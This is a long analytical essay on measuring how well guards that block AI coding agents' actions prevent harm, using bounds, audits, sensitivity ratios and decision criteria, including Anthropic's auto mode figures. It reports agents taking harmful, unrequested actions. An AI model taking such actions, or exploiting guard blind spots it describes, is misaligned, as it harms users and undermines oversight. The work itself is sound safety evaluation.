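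In a simulation by Kallus, the bounds on the share harmed shrank from between 0 and 50% to a single value of 25% as the features became more informative. In general, the share harmed is known exactly only if, within practically every group, either the outcome with the treatment or the outcome without it is certain. A guard would meet this condition if no block of any kind were ever followed by harm. In that case, j would be zero and the share of blocks that prevented harm would equal precision.

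Kallus's method requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding. A guard's ordinary log rarely meets both requirements, so p(x) has to come from an audit or an experiment, and uncertainty about p(x) widens the bounds. If the evaluator knew only that at most 40 of the blocked migration steps were harmful, the lower bound of 30 would drop to zero. The bounds do not identify which blocks caused harm, and they describe only the population studied. Kallus notes that a sample that is unrepresentative in unrecorded ways adds further uncertainty.

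### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

That last problem affects the main production evidence on the harm that auto mode prevents. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity scale described above and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The auto mode rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested, and Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

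That conclusion may be right, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be flagged and contain serious harm, which reverses the ranking. The breakdown value is about 2.6, so flagged sessions with serious harm are more common in manual mode unless the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often. A difference that large is conceivable, because agents work for longer stretches in auto mode and there is more to flag in a longer session. But if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the comparison understates auto mode's advantage.

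Auto mode was still optional at the time, so users also chose their mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Manual sessions may therefore have included more work in which harm of severity 7 was possible, which would make auto mode look better than it is. Sessions can also change mode partway through, because repeated blocks send auto mode back to manual approval. If Anthropic counted those sessions as manual, it moved some of the riskiest auto mode sessions into the manual group.

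To bound the rate of serious harm in each mode, an evaluator would need each mode's flag rate and a random audit of its unflagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of sessions in both modes, and an audit of 3,000 unflagged sessions in each mode finds no serious harm. The true rate among unflagged sessions could still be as high as about 0.1%. Ignoring sampling error in the flagged percentages, the overall rate of serious harm would be between 0.06% and 0.16% for manual sessions and between 0.02% and 0.12% for auto mode sessions. These intervals overlap, so it would remain uncertain which mode has the higher rate. To separate the intervals, the audit would have to find no serious harm in about 7,600 unflagged auto mode sessions. The estimates would still exclude accounts that didn't agree to share data.

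Even then, the difference between the two rates would not be the effect of auto mode, because the sessions in each mode differ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that without assumptions about how users choose a mode, the worst-case interval for an average effect is always as wide as the outcome's full range. For serious harm, that is 100 percentage points. Randomly assigning sessions to modes would remove this problem.

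Suppose Anthropic had assigned sessions at random, graded all of them and found the same 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would then have reduced the rate of serious harm by 3.9 points compared with manual approval. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, it would have prevented serious harm in 3.9% to 6.3% of sessions and caused it in 0 to 2.4%. These figures would still be relative to manual approval, which also stops some harmful actions. Measuring all the harm that auto mode prevents would require a third group of sessions with no guard, run where the damage could be contained.

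## Comparing two guards on the same log

An operator considering a new guard needs to know whether it is better than the deployed one, which can be much easier to find out than how good either one is. Suppose the operator runs the new guard on every action in the invented log. It would block 800 of the 1,000 actions that the deployed guard blocked, and 200 actions that the deployed guard allowed.

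| | Deployed guard let it run | Deployed guard blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed guard would let it run | 98,800 actions, 138 harmful | 200 actions, 0 to 200 harmful |
| Proposed guard would block it | 200 actions, 60 harmful | 800 actions, 0 to 800 harmful |

The deployed guard blocked between 0 and 1,000 harmful actions, and the proposed guard would block between 60 and 860. Both guards block the same 800 actions, and however many of those are harmful, that number adds equally to both totals and cancels in the difference. Subtracting the deployed guard's interval from the proposed guard's ignores this and gives a difference between −940 and +860. Reaching −940 would require counting all 800 shared blocks as harmful for the deployed guard and harmless for the proposed one, which is impossible because they are the same actions.

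Only actions on which the two guards disagree affect the difference in how many harmful actions they block. The proposed guard would stop 60 harmful actions that ran and release 200 blocked actions, of which between 0 and 200 are harmful. The difference, proposed minus current, is therefore between −140 and +60, an interval 200 wide instead of 1,800.

Counting the harm that gets through gives the same answer. The deployed guard let 198 harmful actions run. The proposed guard would let through 138 plus the number of released actions that are harmful, so between 138 and 338. The change is therefore −60 to +140, which is the same interval with the signs reversed. No unknown term has to cancel in this subtraction, because the deployed guard's residual harm is known exactly from the log.

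### Four hundred actions decide the comparison

Both guards block 1,000 actions, so the one that blocks more harmful actions also blocks fewer harmless ones. If all harms are equally severe, the proposed guard is better when fewer than 60 of the 200 released actions are harmful, regardless of how the operator weighs damage against interruptions.

An audit can therefore concentrate on those 200. Suppose the evaluator checks a random 100 of them and finds 10 harmful. Then about 12 to 28 of the 200 are harmful, and the proposed guard would block 32 to 48 more harmful actions than the deployed one. If the evaluator had instead drawn the 100 from all 1,000 blocks, only about 20 would have been among these 200. The margin of error on the deployed guard's precision would have been about 9 points, which is larger than the 3 to 5 point difference between the guards.

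The 200 executed actions that the proposed guard would block also need a careful check. If the original audit found only four in five of the harmful ones, the true number is 75, not 60. These 200 actions and the released actions make up the 400 out of 100,000 that matter to the comparison.

Some disagreements may be noise. Claude Code's checker gave different verdicts on the same actions when Yang and colleagues ran it three times. An evaluator should therefore also rerun the deployed guard and see how often its new verdicts differ from the logged ones.

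### When the guards block different numbers

Each guard in the example blocks 1,000 actions, so dividing by 1,000 turns the difference in harmful blocks into a difference in block precision of −14 to +6 percentage points. The cancellation is only partial if the totals differ. Let s be the number of harmful actions among the shared blocks, a the number among those that only the proposed guard blocks, and c the number among those that only the deployed guard blocks. If the proposed guard blocks n₁ actions and the deployed guard n₀, then

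difference in precision = s × (1/n₁ − 1/n₀) + a/n₁ − c/n₀

Suppose the proposed guard would stop only 100 of the executed actions, 30 of them harmful, for a total of 900 blocks. Each harmful shared block now adds 1/900 to the proposed guard's precision but 1/1,000 to the deployed guard's. Over 800 shared blocks, this difference can add up to 8.9 percentage points. The proposed guard's precision minus the deployed guard's is between −16.7 and +12.2 points, still a far narrower range than the −96.7 to +92.2 points from subtracting separate intervals.

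Precision can also be a misleading way to choose between guards that block different numbers of actions. A guard that releases 200 of the 1,000 actions the deployed guard blocked, and blocks nothing new, cannot prevent more harm than the deployed guard, but its precision could be up to 20 percentage points higher. Its precision could also be up to 20 points lower, if the released actions were the only harmful ones.

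### Which measures gain from cancellation

Guerdan and colleagues developed this approach for comparing any new decision rule with an existing one. They divide cases into eight groups by the new decision, the old decision and the outcome. The data determine the sizes of the four groups that the old rule let through and limit the sizes of the other four. Every performance measure is a function of these eight sizes, so an analyst can search directly for the smallest and largest possible difference between the rules' scores. Guerdan and colleagues call this range the δ-regret interval, where regret is the new rule's score minus the old rule's.

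In their notation, decision 1 is the one that reveals the outcome, such as granting a loan. For a guard, decision 1 lets an action run and decision 0 blocks it. If an outcome of 1 means harm, as before, their "negative predictive value" is the share of blocked actions that were harmless, or one minus block precision. Their "positive predictive value" is the executed harm rate. The table gives the change from the deployed guard to the proposed one, in percentage points.

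| Measure for a guard | In their terms | Separate intervals subtracted | Difference bounded directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block precision | 1 − negative predictive value | −94 to +86 | −14 to +6 |
| Miss rate | true positive rate | −86 to +68 | −30 to +35 |
| False positive rate | 1 − false positive rate | −0.86 to +0.94 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Executed harm rate | positive predictive value | −0.06 to +0.14 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

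Guerdan and colleagues prove that the direct method does not help with positive predictive value, which here describes the actions a guard allows. Both guards let the same 98,800 actions run, and the log already contains those outcomes, so there is no shared uncertainty to cancel. The method helps most with block precision. Readers who know positive predictive value from spam filters, where it means the precision of the flagged items, could mistake this result for one about block precision.

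For negative predictive value, the theorem says that the interval shrinks by at least

2α / (the larger of the two block rates)

where α is the width of the uncertainty about harm in the shared blocks, as a share of all actions. Here α is 0.8% and both block rates are 1%, so the interval shrinks by 160 points, from 180 to 20. The gain is large when the guards share most of their blocks and little is known about them. The miss rate gains less because the shared blocks still affect its denominator, the total number of harmful attempts.

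### Adding a sensitivity limit

The direct method also works with limits on how much the harm rates of blocked and executed actions differ. Suppose the 200 released actions are all destructive commands, and each is one to five times as likely to be harmful as an executed destructive command, for which the rate is 10%. Then 20 to 100 of the released actions are harmful, and the difference between the guards is between −40 and +40. Applying the same limits to each guard separately and then subtracting gives a range of −280 to +280.

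The claim that the proposed guard blocks more harmful actions has a breakdown value of 3 with the direct method and 1.5 with separate intervals. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar gain in simulated data, where they could confirm a difference in true positive rates up to a sensitivity parameter of 2.3 with the direct method and 1.4 with subtraction.

This step needs an assumption that the interval of −140 to +60 does not. Guerdan and colleagues assume that the new rule uses only recorded features, so the cases it releases are typical of blocked cases with those features. A guard that reads the whole transcript will use details missing from the analyst's table to choose which destructive commands to release. If it chose badly, all 200 released commands could be harmful even if no more than half of the 800 blocked destructive commands were. An evaluator therefore has to justify the limit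 for the released commands themselves, not just for blocked commands in general. Guerdan and colleagues note that the intervals tend to be uninformative when the new rule also uses the unrecorded factors.

### A test on healthcare enrolment

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors used a risk score to help decide whom to enrol, and the researchers asked how a rule based only on predicted cost would compare. The dataset of about 48,000 records is a synthetic version, released to protect patients' privacy, that preserves the averages and correlations of the original.

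Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of the patients in those records, and with 99% of outcomes missing, the intervals were uninformative. The researchers therefore limited the comparison to all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 others chosen at random, and used the marginal sensitivity model with a parameter of 1.2.

With the direct method, the cost rule had a lower negative predictive value than the doctors in every group except white patients under 65. Separate intervals supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers do not present this as an evaluation of the programme. The parameter of 1.2 is also a strong assumption. The corresponding ratio within kinds of action must reach about 6.2 before half of the deployed guard's blocks can be correct.

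The direct interval also leaves less room for estimation error. In small simulated samples, the wider interval contained the true difference more often only because of its width. An evaluator using the direct method should add a margin for sampling error to both ends.

### Keeping the old decision where evidence is missing

A guard has two options, but an agent choosing a tool may have dozens. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) derives the same cancellation for that case. It assumes that the logging system chose tools at random with known probabilities, some of which may be zero. A choice with zero probability is unsupported because the log cannot contain its outcome.

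The data determine the difference between two policies exactly if both make every unsupported choice equally often in practically every situation. Otherwise the narrowest possible interval has width

W = R × average of Σ |π₁(a) − π₀(a)|

Here R is the range of possible outcomes, π₁(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the new and old policies choose action a, and the sum covers only unsupported actions. For the two guards, the outcome is harm or no harm, so R is 1. The unsupported choices are running actions that the deployed guard blocked, and the guards disagree on 200 of those. W is therefore 200 in 100,000, which matches the width of the interval from −140 to +60.

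Li tested the idea on 1,930 public requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. For each request, a policy picks one function from a list or abstains. A correct call scores +1, a wrong call −1 and abstention 0. The benchmark contains all the answers, but Li revealed the result of only one randomly chosen option per training request. In five runs, Li also gave some functions no chance of appearing in the log. The old policy matched words in the request to words in the function descriptions.

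| New policy | Runs in which the difference had one possible value | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selector | 0 of 5 | 0.13 |
| Learned selector, abstaining from unsupported choices | 0 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Learned selector, falling back on the old policy | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Abstaining made the comparison less certain. When both policies pick the same unsupported function, its unknown result cancels out, but if the new policy abstains instead, the old policy's unknown result remains in the comparison. The fallback in the last row copies the old policy only where the two policies disagree and at least one of their choices is unsupported.

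An operator could use the same fallback for the two guards by continuing to block all 1,000 actions and adding the 200 new blocks. The combined guard would stop exactly 60 more harmful actions and 140 more harmless ones. The change in precision would still be uncertain, because the total number of blocks rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Precision could rise by up to 5 percentage points or fall by up to 11.7, and would rise only if the deployed guard's precision is below 30%. The operator would also lose the chance to release actions that the deployed guard blocked by mistake. Li notes that, for tools too, a fallback preserves the old policy's risks along with its behaviour.

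Sampling error remains even when the width is zero. Li's procedure certifies an upgrade only if the lower end of the interval, including a margin for sampling, is above zero. None of the 15 runs on this benchmark met that condition, probably in large part because the test sets had only 57 to 132 requests. Li's margin assumes little beyond a limit on how far each request can move the estimate. If that range is 2 for each of 100 requests, the margin is about 0.27 in either direction at 95% confidence, so only a very large improvement could be certified.

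### Learning a better rule from confounded records

Both guards in the example already existed. An operator may instead want to use the log to design a new rule, which means predicting how each of many candidate rules would perform. Researchers call this prediction off-policy evaluation. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment from the records of patients who received the standard one.

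The usual method gives more weight to cases that the old rule rarely let through. In the invented log, 1,200 of 2,000 destructive commands ran, so each one that ran counts as 1.67 commands. Of those that ran, 120 were harmful, so the method estimates that 200 would be harmful if a new rule let all 2,000 run. This estimate is too low if the guard used unrecorded information to block harmful commands, because those commands then had less than a 60% chance of running.

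*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) lets the weights vary within the limits of the marginal sensitivity model. With a parameter of 5, a harmful command's chance of running could be anywhere from 23% to 88%. Each of the 120 harmful commands that ran then stands for between 1.13 and 4.33 commands, so between 136 and 520 of the 2,000 are harmful. Kallus and Zhou choose the rule with the best worst-case result relative to a baseline, such as current practice. Because keeping the baseline is one of the options, the chosen rule should do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, as long as the parameter is large enough.

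Kallus and Zhou's case study shows the danger of skipping this step. An observational study had suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. Researchers had to stop the hormone arm of a randomized trial early because heart disease was more common in it. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from data based on the observational study and checked them against the trial. Rules that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while the robust method could still find improvements.

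The answer depends on the baseline, which here is the operator's current policy. Suppose blocking a harmless command counts as a loss of 1 and running a harmful one as a loss of 5. If 520 of the destructive commands are harmful, the total loss is 2,600 from running all the destructive commands and 1,480 from blocking them all. If 136 are harmful, the totals are 680 and 1,864. An operator who now runs them all, or blocks them all, would keep doing so because switching to the other policy might make things worse.

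### Sharper estimates, and a dispute about them

Kallus and Zhou's method solves a difficult optimization problem with weights that are often unstable. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an explicit formula for the worst-case value of a policy, and an estimator with the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator. The paper compares the methods on simulated data, with the sensitivity parameter set to the true strength of the confounding. The scores below are losses relative to choosing at random, so lower is better.

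| Confounding strength | Standard method that ignores confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.30 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| 16 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

The new estimator did worst of the three when confounding was weak and best when it was strong.

The method of Hess and colleagues is less suitable for comparing two guards. To bound the difference between a policy and a baseline, they subtract the lowest possible value of one from the highest possible value of the other. If two identical rules both let all 2,000 destructive commands run, this formula allows one to cause up to 520 − 136 = 384 more harmful actions than the other. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the uncertain effect by the difference between the two policies' decisions, so its bound is correctly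 zero wherever the policies agree.

The two papers also disagree about Kallus and Zhou's interval for the difference from a baseline. Hess and colleagues describe it as the narrowest possible, while Jin and colleagues call it loose and say that it makes the chosen policies too cautious. Hess and colleagues also treat maximizing the worst-case value and maximizing the worst-case improvement as equivalent aims, but Jin and colleagues point out that the two can select different policies. In the case of the destructive commands, blocking them all has the lower worst-case cost, at 1,864 against 2,600, so an operator who cared only about that cost would block them regardless of current practice.

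All of these methods need overlap, so they cannot evaluate the release of a kind of action that the deployed guard always blocks.

### Sessions with many decisions

The interval of −140 to +60 is calculated for a fixed list of proposed actions. But a block changes what the agent does next, so one disagreement between the guards can change the rest of a session.

To weight a whole session, the evaluator divides each decision's probability under the new rule by its probability under the old one, then multiplies the ratios. Errors in the ratios multiply too. If unrecorded information could make each ratio wrong by a factor of up to 1.1, the possible error in a weighted estimate, such as 2% of sessions ending in harm, grows with the number of decisions per session.

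| Decisions per session | Largest error in a session's weight | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 0.8% to 5.2% |
| 20 | 6.7 times | 0.3% to 13.5% |
| 50 | 117 times | 0.02% to 100% |

These limits are crude, since the weights are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. But *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) confirms that when hidden factors can affect every decision, even a little confounding at each step can bias the estimate by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

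Bounds can be narrower if hidden factors affect only one decision. The main example in Namkoong and colleagues' paper is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded conditions, such as undiagnosed heart failure. They assume that the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. In simulations of sepsis care and of interventions for autistic children, their bounds under this assumption were narrow enough to choose between policies at meaningful levels of confounding, while a simpler bound became useless with almost no confounding.

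Sometimes only one decision in an agent's session is confounded. For example, a person might approve a plan at the start for reasons that nobody writes down, then leave later decisions to an automated guard whose inputs the operator has saved. If a person approves every command, all of the decisions may be confounded.

Cancellation lets us compare two guards over whole sessions without weights. A session unfolds the same way under either guard until they first disagree, provided that both give the agent the same reasons for their blocks, so sessions without a disagreement contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose the invented log has 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each, and the 400 disagreements fall at random. About 360 sessions, or 18%, then contain at least one disagreement. If 40 of those ended in harm under the deployed guard, the proposed guard would change the number of harmful sessions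 by between −40 and +320.

That interval also widens as sessions get longer, but it is never wider than the share of sessions with a disagreement. At the same rate of disagreement, that share is about 4% for sessions of 10 actions and 55% for sessions of 200. An operator can narrow the interval by restoring the saved state at the first disagreement and letting the agent continue in a sandbox under the proposed guard. In the example, that means rerunning about 360 sessions instead of 2,000.

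## Choosing the assumptions and acting on an interval

Without an audit or an experiment, an evaluator can narrow the interval for block precision only by assuming a limit on how much more harmful blocked actions are than executed ones. An operator needs a reason to believe that limit, and then has to decide whether to keep, loosen or remove the guard while precision could still be anywhere in the interval.

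### Hiding a feature that the log records

An analyst can't measure the effect of an unrecorded feature, but can hide a recorded one and see how much the answer changes. Statisticians call this benchmarking. For example, if the invented log also recorded whether the target of each destructive command had a recent backup, the analyst could hide that field and recompute the answer.

| Destructive commands | Ran | Ran and did harm | Executed harm rate | Blocked |
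|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 200 | 80 | 40% | 600 |
| Backup | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 200 |
| All | 1,200 | 120 | 10% | 800 |

If blocked and executed commands with the same backup status are equally likely to do harm, 248 of the 800 blocked commands (31%) would have done harm. An analyst who could not see backup status would compare this 31% with the 10% for all executed commands, a ratio of 3.1. A cap of 5 on the ratio therefore allows for a hidden feature that affects harm somewhat more than backups do.

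The benchmark is different under the marginal sensitivity model, which limits the odds of execution. Those odds are 1.5 for all destructive commands, 0.33 without a backup and 5 with one, so hiding the backups changes them by a factor of up to 4.5. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) calculates benchmarks this way for a study of right heart catheterization, a procedure for monitoring seriously ill patients. The data suggested that the procedure reduced survival at 30 days. But hiding almost any recorded patient characteristic changed the odds of treatment by more than would be needed to overturn that finding. Only eight or nine characteristics, depending on the method, had a smaller effect. The paper concludes that a weak hidden factor could explain the result.

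*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) divides the benchmark into three separate measures: how well a recorded feature predicts the outcome, how well it predicts which cases have outcomes, and how closely the two effects align.

Benchmarks also have sampling error. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) examines whether a child's death affects a surviving sibling's education. The data did not show whether the dead child had been disabled, so the paper compares the effect of the death with that of a recorded benchmark, whether the mother had given birth as a teenager. The comparison was inconclusive after allowing for sampling error, because the coefficient for a teenage birth could be as large as 0.383 in magnitude and the one for a sibling's death as small as 0.344.

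The larger problem is that a hidden feature may be stronger than any recorded one. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), benchmarks imply no limit on the real confounder unless the analyst makes the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded features. Benchmarking also cannot rule out confounding, and it works best when researchers already know which kinds of feature matter, according to *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025). For a guard that reads the whole transcript, the most important feature may well be the user's request, which the analyst's table often lacks. In that case, a benchmark of 3.1 is a good reason to reject a cap of 2, but it is weak evidence that a cap of 5 is high enough.

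### Outcomes of actions the guard once blocked

Some blocked actions run later, and their outcomes give more direct evidence. Suppose users override 50 of the blocks on destructive commands, and 10 of those commands do harm. The harm rate is 20%, twice the rate among destructive commands that the guard allowed. But users mostly override blocks they believe are mistaken, so the commands that stayed blocked would probably do harm more often. The ratio of 2 is therefore more useful as a lower bound than as an estimate.

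If the operator retires one of the guard's rules, every command that the rule used to stop will run, so the result no longer depends on which blocks users choose to override. It still depends on the operator, who will tend to retire rules that seem unnecessary. Conditions may also have changed since the original blocks, for instance if somebody has added backups.

A random audit is the strongest check. If it finds a precision of 60%, blocked actions must be harmful about 7.5 times as often as executed ones of the same kind, so a cap of 5 on that ratio is wrong. Sampling error would not explain the gap if the audit covered 100 blocks. Precision would still be at least 51%, while a cap of 5 allows at most 40%, or 47% after allowing for error in the executed harm rates.

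However, this result refutes only the claim that the cap holds for both kinds of action. If all 200 of the other blocked actions were harmful, the remaining harmful actions would be 400 of the 800 blocked destructive commands, or half, which gives a ratio of exactly 5. The auditor should therefore record the kind of each blocked action and calculate a ratio for each kind.

After the audit, the operator no longer needs a ratio to estimate precision in this log. The ratio may still help with next month's log, before anyone has audited it, if the guard and the workload have not changed much.

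### How large the ratio has to be for blocking to pay

An operator may not need to know the ratio exactly. Suppose letting a harmful action run costs 20 times as much as blocking a harmless one. If a share p of some group of actions is harmful, blocking the group costs 1 − p per action and letting it run costs 20p. Blocking is cheaper when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

The breakdown value is the ratio that makes precision equal this break-even point. In the undivided log, the executed harm rate is 0.2%, so blocking is worthwhile if the ratio is at least 24. In the log split by kind, a ratio of 1 gives a precision of 8%, so a ratio of 0.6 is enough. These breakdown values are minimums, whereas the bank study's value of 1.69 was a maximum, so hidden factors that make blocked actions more harmful strengthen the case for blocking.

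Both ratios correspond to the same 48 harmful blocks. Since the split already accounts for the high share of destructive commands among the blocks, blocking would lose money only if blocked commands were considerably safer than executed commands of the same kind. Auto mode's ratio on ambiguous requests was about 1, because the actions it blocked were about as likely to be out of scope as the ones it allowed. Even a guard that performed this poorly would save more than it cost here.

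The lower figure is not necessarily more reliable. If the harm rate among executed destructive commands were at the low end of its margin of error, the required ratio would be 0.7. An analyst could also try many ways of splitting the log until one gave a convenient answer, so it is better to choose the features before calculating anything.

Even with a ratio of 0.6, some blocks may not be worthwhile. Blocking is worthwhile for destructive commands if their ratio is above about 0.5, but for the other 200 actions only if their ratio is above about 60. The average doesn't show this difference, but the operator can decide separately for each kind.

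### Sampling error at the ends of an interval

The ends of an interval are also estimates. In the earlier audit of 400 randomly chosen blocks, 216 were harmful and the evaluator could not settle another 40. Depending on how many of those 40 were harmful, the harmful share of the sample was between 54% and 64%. Drawing more blocks would reduce only the sampling error at each end. Reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately helps the operator decide whether to pay for a larger sample or for a better investigation of the unsettled blocks.

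The usual way to account for sampling error is to extend each end of the estimated range by 1.96 standard errors, so that the resulting interval contains the whole true range about 95% of the time. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) points out that a researcher may instead want an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time, which can be shorter.

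Suppose the true precision is 54%, at the bottom of the range. The reported interval will miss it if its lower limit is above 54%. The upper limit is very unlikely to be below 54%, because the top of the range is more than five standard errors away. Since the interval can realistically miss in only one direction, the evaluator can allow a 5% chance of error there instead of 2.5%, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.64. The same reasoning applies if the true precision is at the top of the range, and the interval is even less likely to miss a value in the middle.

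This reasoning fails when the range is narrow. If the evaluator had settled every block in the sample, the two ends would coincide, the interval could miss in both directions, and a multiplier of 1.64 would give only 90% coverage. An evaluator who left a single block unsettled could also switch to the smaller multiplier and report a shorter interval for knowing less. Imbens and Manski therefore choose a multiplier c that changes gradually with the width of the range:

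Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Here w is the width of the range, s is the larger of the standard errors at its two ends, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Unsettled blocks in the sample of 400 | Range from missing outcomes | Multiplier | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.96 | 56.3% to 63.7% |
| 4 | 59.5% to 60.5% | 1.76 | 56.1% to 63.8% |
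| 40 | 54% to 64% | 1.64 | 50.8% to 67.1% |

Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the proof for this method implicitly assumes that the estimated width becomes extremely accurate as the true width approaches zero. Stoye shows that averages with missing data meet this condition, so the method is valid for the audit. It may not be valid when the two ends come from different sources, as they can in an experiment with several guards. For such cases, Stoye gives another interval, which can be empty if the estimated lower end is far above the estimated upper end. An empty interval is a warning that the assumptions may contradict each other.

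The estimated lower end can land slightly above the upper end by chance, though. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) offers an alternative that always gives an interval. In one example from an experiment on effort, the estimated lower end is 0.343 and the estimated upper end is 0.331, and the method gives an interval from 0.318 to 0.356.

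These refinements often don't change the decision about whether to block. Every interval in the table is far above the break-even precision of 4.8%, so neither a larger sample nor a different multiplier would change what the operator should do.

### Deciding when the interval includes the break-even point

If the whole interval for a group of actions is above 4.8%, blocking is the better choice wherever the true value lies. If the ratio for the destructive commands is between 1 and 5, then between 10% and 50% of the blocked ones are harmful, so blocking is better. A cap of 5 is not credible for the other 200 blocks. If the operator considers any ratio from 1 to 100 possible, precision for these blocks is between 0.08% and 8%, and the better choice depends on the true value.

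Manski describes three criteria for such cases. The operator can minimize the worst possible loss, the largest possible regret, or the average loss over a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the operator's beliefs. Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the same true value.

Minimax regret leads to a simple rule. Let the interval run from p₁ to p₂, and let t be the break-even precision of 1/21. Letting an action run costs 20p − (1 − p) more than blocking it, which equals 21(p − t). An operator who blocks therefore has the most to regret if precision is p₁, and the regret is 21(t − p₁). An operator who lets the actions run has the most to regret if precision is p₂, and the regret is 21(p₂ − t). Blocking has the smaller maximum regret when

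t − p₁ < p₂ − t, or (p₁ + p₂)/2 > t

The operator should therefore block if the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even precision. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) proves the same rule for medical and social treatments. Even a randomized trial usually cannot determine the probability that a treatment makes a person better off, because nobody can be observed both with and without the treatment. Their policy is to treat when the midpoint of the bounds on that probability exceeds a threshold set by the relative value of helping and harming.

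For the 200 blocks, the criteria disagree. Costs are per action, in units of one needless block.

| Criterion | If blocked | If allowed to run | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 1.00 | 1.60 | Block |
| Largest regret | 0.98 | 0.68 | Run |
| Average loss, all values equally likely | 0.96 | 0.81 | Run |
| Average loss, 75% chance of 8% and 25% chance of 0.08% | 0.94 | 1.20 | Block |

The worst-loss criterion compares the loss from blocking if precision is 0.08% with the loss from running the actions if precision is 8%. Precision cannot have both values, so the criterion is hard to justify for an operator who cares about needless blocks as well as harm. It suits an operator who must guarantee that losses stay below some limit. Rambachan and colleagues use the equivalent criterion for lending, judging approval by the highest default risk consistent with the assumptions and refusal by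 the lowest.

The result of averaging over a prior depends only on the prior's mean, because both costs are linear in p. If all values in the interval are equally likely, the mean is the midpoint, so averaging and minimax regret give the same answer. The conclusion in the last row of the table is the opposite because the prior there has a mean of 6%.

An operator can also block some of the actions at random and let the rest run. Manski compares this with not putting all one's eggs in one basket, since it limits the damage from either kind of mistake. Blocking about 41% of these 200 actions would reduce the largest possible regret from 0.68 to 0.40. The operator would also see the outcomes of the actions that ran, which would narrow the interval for the next decision.

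These calculations treat the ends of the interval as known. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) recommends this shortcut when the dataset is so large that missing outcomes are the only real problem. With smaller samples, the theory is more complicated, and minimax regret may not select a single decision rule. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) discusses a policy maker who has an estimate of an effect in one population and knows only that the effect in another differs by at most k. If k is more than about 1.25 standard errors, infinitely many decision rules minimize maximum regret. Two operators could therefore apply the criterion correctly to the same data and act differently.

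### When ignorance favours blocking

If precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, far above the break-even point of 4.8%. The loss per action could exceed that of the best choice by at most 1 if the operator blocks, and by as much as 20 if the operator lets the actions run. An operator who uses minimax regret and knows nothing about a group of actions should therefore block it whenever a missed harm is a greater loss than a needless block. The assumed losses determine this decision without any evidence about the actions.

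The same argument would justify blocking every action of a new agent. An operator with no log knows none of the outcomes, so the interval for every kind of action would be 0 to 100%.

In practice, outcomes from executed actions limit the argument. Only 0.2% of the 99,000 executed actions in the invented log were harmful. Blocking them all would prevent 198 harmful actions, equivalent to 3,960 needless blocks at 20 each, but would cause 98,802 needless blocks. Even without a log, an operator knows that reading a file rarely destroys anything. Manski notes that the possibilities a decision maker considers are subjective but should be credible, so the operator can rule out a 100% harm rate for reading files.

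The damage done by a needless block also depends on how many blocks there are. One needless block a day may be a minor interruption, but an agent that can't do anything is worthless. As blocks become more common, each additional needless one may do more damage, which would raise the break-even precision. If a needless block were as bad as a missed harm, the break-even precision would be 50%, and an interval from 0 to 100% would give no reason to prefer either choice.

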